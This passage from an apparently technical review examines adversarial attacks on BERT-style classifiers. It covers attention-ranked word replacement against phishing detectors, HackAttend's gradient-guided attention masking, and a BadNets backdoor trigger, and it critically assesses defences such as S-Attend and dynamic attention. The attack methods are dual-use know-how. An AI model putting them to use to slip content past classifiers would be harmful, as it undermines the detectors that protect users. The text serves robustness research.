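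Altering more tokens helps an attack even if the ranking is worthless. Suppose that three tokens in a 35-token message reveal its class. Three tokens chosen at random would include at least one of them 24% of the time, and ten would 65% of the time. The stronger effect of altering 10 tokens instead of 3 is therefore not evidence for the ranking. However, the number of tokens can't explain why untargeted attacks did so little, if they really altered as many.

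The researchers suggest that XLM-RoBERTa loses more than mBERT when the attack alters 10 tokens because its attention is more concentrated, which exposes its most important tokens. They don't measure how concentrated the attention is. Their explanation seems to predict the largest difference when the attack alters only the top few tokens, but XLM-RoBERTa loses less than mBERT in that case with all three kinds of edit.

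How the attack treats special tokens and punctuation could matter too. Last-layer attention in pre-trained BERT often goes to periods and commas. If the two detectors behave similarly and the attack doesn't exclude punctuation, some of the top three tokens may have little connection to the label. Gemini also had instructions to preserve phone numbers and names, so the attack would have left unchanged any that ranked highly.

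These results are compatible with the 2019 footnote, in which replacing the word with the highest last-layer attention succeeded less than 10% of the time. That attack changed one word per review, while the damaging phishing attacks changed 6 or 10 tokens. Changing more tokens can also let an attack succeed when last-layer attention is highest on the wrong word in the right phrase, which may happen often.

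The kind of edit matters at least as much. Translation is the edit most like replacing a word with a synonym, and it did little damage even at 10 tokens, probably because multilingual models represent a word and its translation similarly. Changing the spacing breaks familiar words into fragments, so the model receives quite different tokens. ASMAX-GR could insert only one word, but it could choose any word in the vocabulary, which can also be a drastic change.

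The tasks differ as well. A phishing message may depend on a few words about money or passwords, whereas a long restaurant review often repeats its opinion. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of typos and filler words in prompts to text-generating models, found that harm depends on whether the rest of the text can replace the lost evidence, not on how much attention the edit diverts. In maths problems, most failures involved numbers, which usually can't be recovered from the surrounding text. If the same holds for classifiers, an attack that alters 10 tokens of a short message may succeed because little other evidence remains, even if attention is a mediocre guide to which words matter.

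### Taking the replacement from inside the model

Some attacks described as attention-based don't use attention weights. *Adversarial Lens* (Dhole, 2025) took the replacement word from a model's intermediate layers and chose its position in other ways. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text generator that also judged the quality of arguments in this study.

The method uses a tuned lens, a small learned map that converts a layer's output into a prediction of the next token and is trained to make that prediction resemble the last layer's. The attack replaces the token at position $x$ with a token that layer $l$ predicts there. In a second version, Llama also rewrites everything after the replacement to make the text read more smoothly. For the main test, Dhole set $x = 10$ and $l = 18$, so the attack changed the tenth token regardless of how much attention it received.

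The idea is that an intermediate prediction is plausible but less refined than the final one, so it might mislead the model without looking strange. In practice, many substitutions damaged the grammar. This may be because Llama predicts the next token at each position, so unless the code shifts the predictions by one place, the attack replaces each word with a guess at the following word.

The effect on accuracy was small. Llama had to choose the better of two arguments in 75 test cases. Its accuracy fell from 42% to 34% (about six cases) with a few examples in the prompt, and from 60% to 57% (about two cases) after fine-tuning. If the accuracies came from separate samples, the standard error of each difference would be about 8 points, so neither drop is convincing evidence of an effect.

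Dhole also varied the layer and the position. With simple substitution, accuracy ranged from 37% to 48% over 36 combinations and exceeded the 42% for the original arguments in 10 of them. Dhole suggests that some late replacements may clarify the text, but with 75 cases, many of these differences could be due to chance.

### The least-attended word

No later attack appears to choose low-attention words deliberately. However, *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) still describes a belief that the words with the highest or lowest attention scores are important to the predictions of self-attention models, and that attackers therefore choose them as possible weak spots. It gives TextFooler as an example of a similar strategy, but TextFooler ranks words by deleting them, not by attention. The survey's wording closely follows the conjecture that Hsieh and colleagues made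 before their experiment. In that experiment, ASMIN never beat ASMAX when both tried random replacements.

The successful high-attention attacks don't show whether low-attention words are worse targets than average. The later attention-based attacks could have tested this with little extra work by also attacking the lowest-ranked words first. Li and colleagues ran this test for masking scores and Sun and colleagues ran it for gradients, and both found that the lowest-ranked words were worse targets than random ones. Nobody seems to have done the same for attention in a multi-word attack on BERT.

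## Attacking the attention weights instead of the words

Replacing a word changes the attention weights, the values and everything computed from them, so a successful word attack can't show what the weights alone contribute. Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, attacked the weights directly with HackAttend, a method that leaves the text unchanged and switches off individual cells of BERT's attention matrices. Each cell holds the attention weight from one position to another in one head.

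### How HackAttend works

BERT uses a mask to avoid attending to padding, the blank positions added to short texts. The mask sets their attention logits to minus infinity, or close to it, so the softmax gives them a weight of zero. HackAttend gives every head its own mask and applies it to ordinary tokens. The other weights in the row then grow so that the row still sums to 1. If [CLS] gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first changes the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

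The search for cells to mask is greedy:

1. Mask each layer's heads in turn and rank the layers by how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Any layer whose removal changes the answer goes to the top.
2. In the top layer, mask the heads one at a time and rank them in the same way.
3. In the top head, rank the cells by the gradient of the loss with respect to the mask, and mask the top 1%. If the gradients are practically zero, rank the cells by attention weight instead.
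4. Run the model. If the answer is still correct, move on to the next head, and then to the next layer.

For a 15-token text, each matrix has 225 cells, and HackAttend masks two of them.

HackAttend probes BERT by editing its attention masks, so an outsider couldn't carry it out by sending the model a text. Anyone able to edit the masks could edit the output directly, and Liong and colleagues say they aren't proposing a real-world attack. Replacing a word can't reproduce the effect of a mask, because it affects all 144 attention matrices at once and never makes a weight exactly zero.

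Shen and colleagues tried something closer to a text-based version, accepting only word replacements that also produced a chosen attention pattern. TextFooler's success rate against BERT-large fell from 48% to 7% when the tokens had to receive nearly equal attention, and to 29% when the most-attended tokens had to stay mostly the same. The 29% result shows that some attacks work without much change in which tokens rank highest.

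### Success rates and random masking

Liong and colleagues tested BERT-base on four tasks. Three are multiple-choice: answering questions about dialogues (DREAM), choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSWAG), and logical reasoning (ReClor). The fourth is labelling the sentiment of movie reviews (SST-2). The last four columns show success rates for different ways of choosing heads and cells.

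| Task | Accuracy before | All random | Ranked heads, random cells | Random heads, gradient cells | HackAttend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 64.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| HellaSWAG | 39.6% | 88.4% | 88.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| ReClor | 51.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% | 100% | 100% |
| SST-2 | 93.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 27.3% | 27.4% |

The attack's success comes almost entirely from the gradients. Ranking the layers and heads barely changes the success rate, and on ReClor it even raises the number of queries, from 5.5 to 7.3. These counts seem to leave out the runs needed for the ranking. When searches on SST-2 almost always fail, they average about 144 queries, or one per head, with or without the ranking.

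Even random masking changes most of BERT's correct answers on the three harder tasks, though it gets up to 144 tries per question. Many of those answers may have been lucky guesses. HellaSWAG has four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. If BERT knew some answers and guessed the rest, about half of its correct answers on HellaSWAG would be guesses, compared with 31% on ReClor, 27% on DREAM and 6% on SST-2. The success rates of random masking follow the same order.

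The masks may also be larger than 1%. Liong and colleagues report an average of 2,151 masked cells per altered matrix on ReClor. With texts cut off at 128 tokens, 1% of a matrix is at most 164 cells. Even if the average counts all four answer options together, which BERT normally reads as separate texts, 1% would be only about 655 cells. However, even with the limit at 0.01%, HackAttend succeeds on 73% of DREAM questions, 92% of HellaSWAG questions and 85% of ReClor questions.

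### Why sentiment was the exception

Liong and colleagues suggest that the success rate on SST-2 is low because BERT can often judge sentiment from keywords and other local features, while answering questions about a passage depends more on attention to connect its parts. They didn't test this hypothesis separately.

*Adversarial Self-Attention for Language Understanding* (Wu, Ding et al., 2022) also starts from the importance of keywords but draws almost the opposite conclusion, although the two papers share two authors. It argues that in sentiment analysis, interfering with attention to a few keywords is enough to cause a mistake.

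One of HackAttend's examples also fits the keyword account poorly. In "A wildly inconsistent emotional experience", masking the attention from "A" to "emotional" moves attention to "inconsistent", and BERT's label changes from negative to positive. Liong and colleagues say that the mask hides an emotional cue. But "inconsistent" makes the review negative, so more attention to it should have helped BERT classify the review correctly.

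The reviews are also short, at 25 tokens on average, so 1% is only about nine cells. Length can't be the whole explanation, because masking about six cells per matrix on DREAM still changed 73% of the answers. BERT's confidence could matter more. A model with 94% accuracy on a two-way choice probably has wider margins than one that often picks the wrong option out of four. Comparing questions that BERT answered with equal confidence would help separate the effect of confidence from that of the type of task.

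Some outside evidence seems to support the hypothesis. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, set all the attention weights in recurrent models to the same value at test time. Accuracy fell by 1 to 8 points on sentiment and news topics, but by 29 to 68 points on tasks that pair two texts. However, their models for paired texts have a bottleneck that BERT lacks. The classifier receives a weighted sum of one text's vectors, and in the simpler design the other text influences only the weights, so making the weights equal hides that other text completely.

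A better test would apply the same change to BERT on all four tasks. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) uses this approach on pretrained language models, replacing their attention matrices with constant ones. If BERT relies less on attention for sentiment than for the other tasks, its accuracy should fall less on sentiment.

### Ranking cells by attention weight

HackAttend also compares attention with gradients, although it ranks cells instead of words. On ReClor, both rankings succeeded 100% of the time, but attention took an average of 22.8 queries and gradients took 7.3. Attention was still better than choosing cells at random, which, with the same ranking of layers and heads, succeeded 78% of the time and took 47 queries.

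As with words, the gradient ranking has an advantage because the gradient already includes the attention weight. A mask affects the loss only through the logits, so the gradient for a cell is $a_{ij}\,(v_j - z_i)\cdot g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output $z_i$.

The advantage is largest in the last layer, where $g_i$ is zero in every row except the [CLS] row. In a 125-token text, 1% of a matrix is 156 cells, which is more than the whole [CLS] row contains. The gradient ranking can therefore mask every cell in that row that supports the correct answer. The attention ranking spreads its 156 cells over 125 rows, so on average about one falls in the [CLS] row.

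The experiment covers only one task, and since both rankings reached 100%, the success rates can't show which ranking is better. SST-2 would have been more informative because attacks often fail there, and it is closer to the 2019 test on Yelp reviews.

### The sensitive twelfth layer

Liong and colleagues counted how often HackAttend had masked each layer in its successful attacks. The twelfth layer stood out on every task except SST-2, where all the layers were about equally sensitive. They attribute the twelfth layer's sensitivity to its role, as the last layer, in handling long-range relations and global context.

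HackAttend's design probably explains part of the result. The search starts with the layer whose removal does the most damage and stops at the first success. On HellaSWAG and ReClor it needs fewer than 12 queries on average, so it often succeeds before it has tried every head in its first layer. The counts mostly show, then, which layer ranks first. The 1% limit also favours the last layer, because the gradient ranking can put all of its cells in the one row that affects the prediction. In a 25-token review, 1% of a matrix covers only about a quarter of that row, which could be why the last layer doesn't stand out on SST-2.

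Even if the last layer is the most sensitive, its attention weights can be a poor guide to which word to replace, because each position already holds information from several words. Suppose a review contains "awful service", and the attention weights from [CLS] are 0.40 for the position of "service" and 0.10 for that of "awful". The table uses invented shares to show where the information in the vectors at these positions comes from.

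| Position | Attention from [CLS] | Share from "awful" | Share from "service" |
|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.10 | 60% | 10% |
| service | 0.40 | 50% | 20% |

Masking the "service" position removes 0.40 of what [CLS] receives. But replacing the word "service" affects only 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.09 of it, while replacing "awful" affects 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.26. ASMAX would still choose "service". The model can therefore be sensitive to masking in the last layer even though last-layer ASMAX has a low success rate.

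Other studies disagree about which layers are most sensitive. Wu and colleagues trained a component to find harmful masks, and it masked the most cells in the bottom layers and fewer towards the top. They argue that the vectors become more alike as they pass through the layers, so where the upper layers attend matters less. *Attention Under Attack* (2026), a study of noise in analog computer chips, finds that attention degrades most in the higher layers. But that noise affects the whole network, so some of the degradation may come from errors that began in lower layers.

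### Training with masked attention

Liong and colleagues also propose a defence called S-Attend, which randomly masks attention cells in every head during training so that the model learns to answer without relying on any particular cell. The table compares S-Attend with ordinary training and with FreeLB, an established method that trains the model on slightly altered word embeddings. The S-Attend results are for the best masking rate on each task, 50% for ReClor and 20% for DREAM.

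| Task and texts | Ordinary training | FreeLB | S-Attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor, original | 51.8% | 50.4% | 52.8% |
| ReClor, TextFooler | 0.8% | 50.2% | 51.4% |
| ReClor, BERT-ATTACK | 2.0% | 49.6% | 51.2% |
| DREAM, original | 64.7% | 65.1% | 64.4% |
| DREAM, TextFooler | 19.3% | 56.2% | 54.6% |
| DREAM, BERT-ATTACK | 3.8% | 55.1% | 53.7% |

These large gains may not measure resistance to a new attack. Liong and colleagues evaluated the models on test sets that the attacks had already altered. If the attacks had targeted the ordinary model, any retrained model would avoid many of the same mistakes. This would also explain why FreeLB, which doesn't mask attention, does about as well as S-Attend. Testing on the same texts a second BERT with ordinary training would show how much of the gain comes from retraining alone.

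S-Attend offers little protection against HackAttend itself. With 1% of cells masked, the attack's success rate stays at 100% on ReClor and falls only from 98.9% to 97.5% on DREAM. With 0.1% masked, it falls from 99.6% to 87.1% on ReClor and from 91.2% to 85.1% on DREAM. Training against random masks evidently doesn't prepare a model well for masks chosen by gradient.

Adversarial Self-Attention, a method by Wu and colleagues, trains the model against harmful masks instead of random ones. An extra component in each layer learns which cells to mask to change the prediction as much as possible, with a penalty for each masked cell. The model learns to keep its prediction the same despite the masks. In "a smile on your face", for example, the component stops "on" from attending to "smile", the word that indicates the positive label.

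For BERT-base, this raises accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7% on PAWS-QQP, which contains sentence pairs designed to mislead models that compare words. Accuracy rises less on two other difficult datasets, from 48.0% to 50.4% on ANLI and from 39.7% to 40.8% on HellaSWAG. These are fixed test sets, so the results don't show how well the model would resist an attacker who searches for replacements.

### Masking the most-attended tokens at test time

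Dynamic attention, a masking defence by Shen and colleagues, is almost ASMAX in reverse. In each layer, it adds up the attention each token receives from all positions and heads, leaves out the special tokens, and masks the highest-scoring ones. For BERT-large, the number masked is a random 10% to 20% of the text's length. This number changes between layers and runs, so an attacker can't count on the same tokens being masked each time.

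The randomness is essential. Shen and colleagues report that masking a fixed number of tokens doesn't lower the attack success rate, because the attacks exploit tokens with less attention, though they need more queries. This suggests that less-attended tokens are vulnerable too.

The table shows TextFooler's success rates on Amazon reviews. A direct attack can query the defended model, while a transferred attack reuses texts that fooled the undefended one. Dropout randomly switches off 10% of neurons, regardless of attention.

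| Defence | Direct | Transferred, one try | Transferred, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Dynamic attention | 53% | 33% | 48% |
| Dropout | 45% | 47% | 93% |

With dynamic attention, TextFooler does at least need more queries for a direct attack, 651 instead of 379. On a spam dataset, dynamic attention works much better, cutting the direct attack's success rate from 44% to 16%, but dropout cuts it to 14%. The benefit against direct attacks could therefore come from randomness alone. Dynamic attention is clearly better than dropout when an attacker can submit the same text repeatedly, probably because its predictions vary less between runs. Shen and colleagues don't report a comparison with masking the same number of random tokens, which would show whether it matters that the masked tokens have high attention.

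### Whether concentrated attention is the cause

S-Attend masks cells regardless of their weight, and Adversarial Self-Attention chooses cells by their effect on the prediction, so none of these defences shows that BERT is vulnerable because it concentrates its attention on a few words.

Wu and colleagues ran a more direct test by training BERT with its highest-attention cells masked. If heavy reliance on those cells caused the weakness, masking them should reduce it more than masking random cells does.

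| Cells masked in training | PAWS-QQP | HellaSWAG | WNUT-17 (rare names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 39.7% | 47.8 |
| Highest attention | 84.6% | 39.9% | 47.3 |
| Random | 86.1% | 40.5% | 48.2 |
| Learned to be harmful | 87.7% | 40.8% | 49.8 |

The WNUT-17 figures are F1 scores. Masking the highest-attention cells did worse than masking random ones on all three tasks. It did worse than no masking only on WNUT-17, although Wu and colleagues call it harmful. They also found that FreeLB's embedding changes hardly alter the attention maps, yet FreeLB raised accuracy on PAWS-QQP to 86.3%. A model can evidently become more robust without training against large shifts in attention.

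High attention does seem harmful in one special case. Shen and colleagues tested BadNets, an attack that plants trigger words in the training data so that the model learns to give a chosen label whenever they appear. Masking the most-attended tokens cut the triggers' success rate from 100% to below 10%, while dropout didn't help. But the attacker had trained the model to rely on those words, so the result is weak evidence about which words are vulnerable in an ordinary model.

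The theory doesn't imply that concentrated attention is especially vulnerable either. Yudin and colleagues propose JaSMin, a training penalty that makes the softmax less sensitive to small changes in its logits. But by their bound, that sensitivity is already low when one position has nearly all the attention. JaSMin substantially reduced the local sensitivity of image models, but this isn't evidence that it would stop word replacements in BERT. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review that covers JaSMin, describes limiting the sensitivity of transformers as an open problem.
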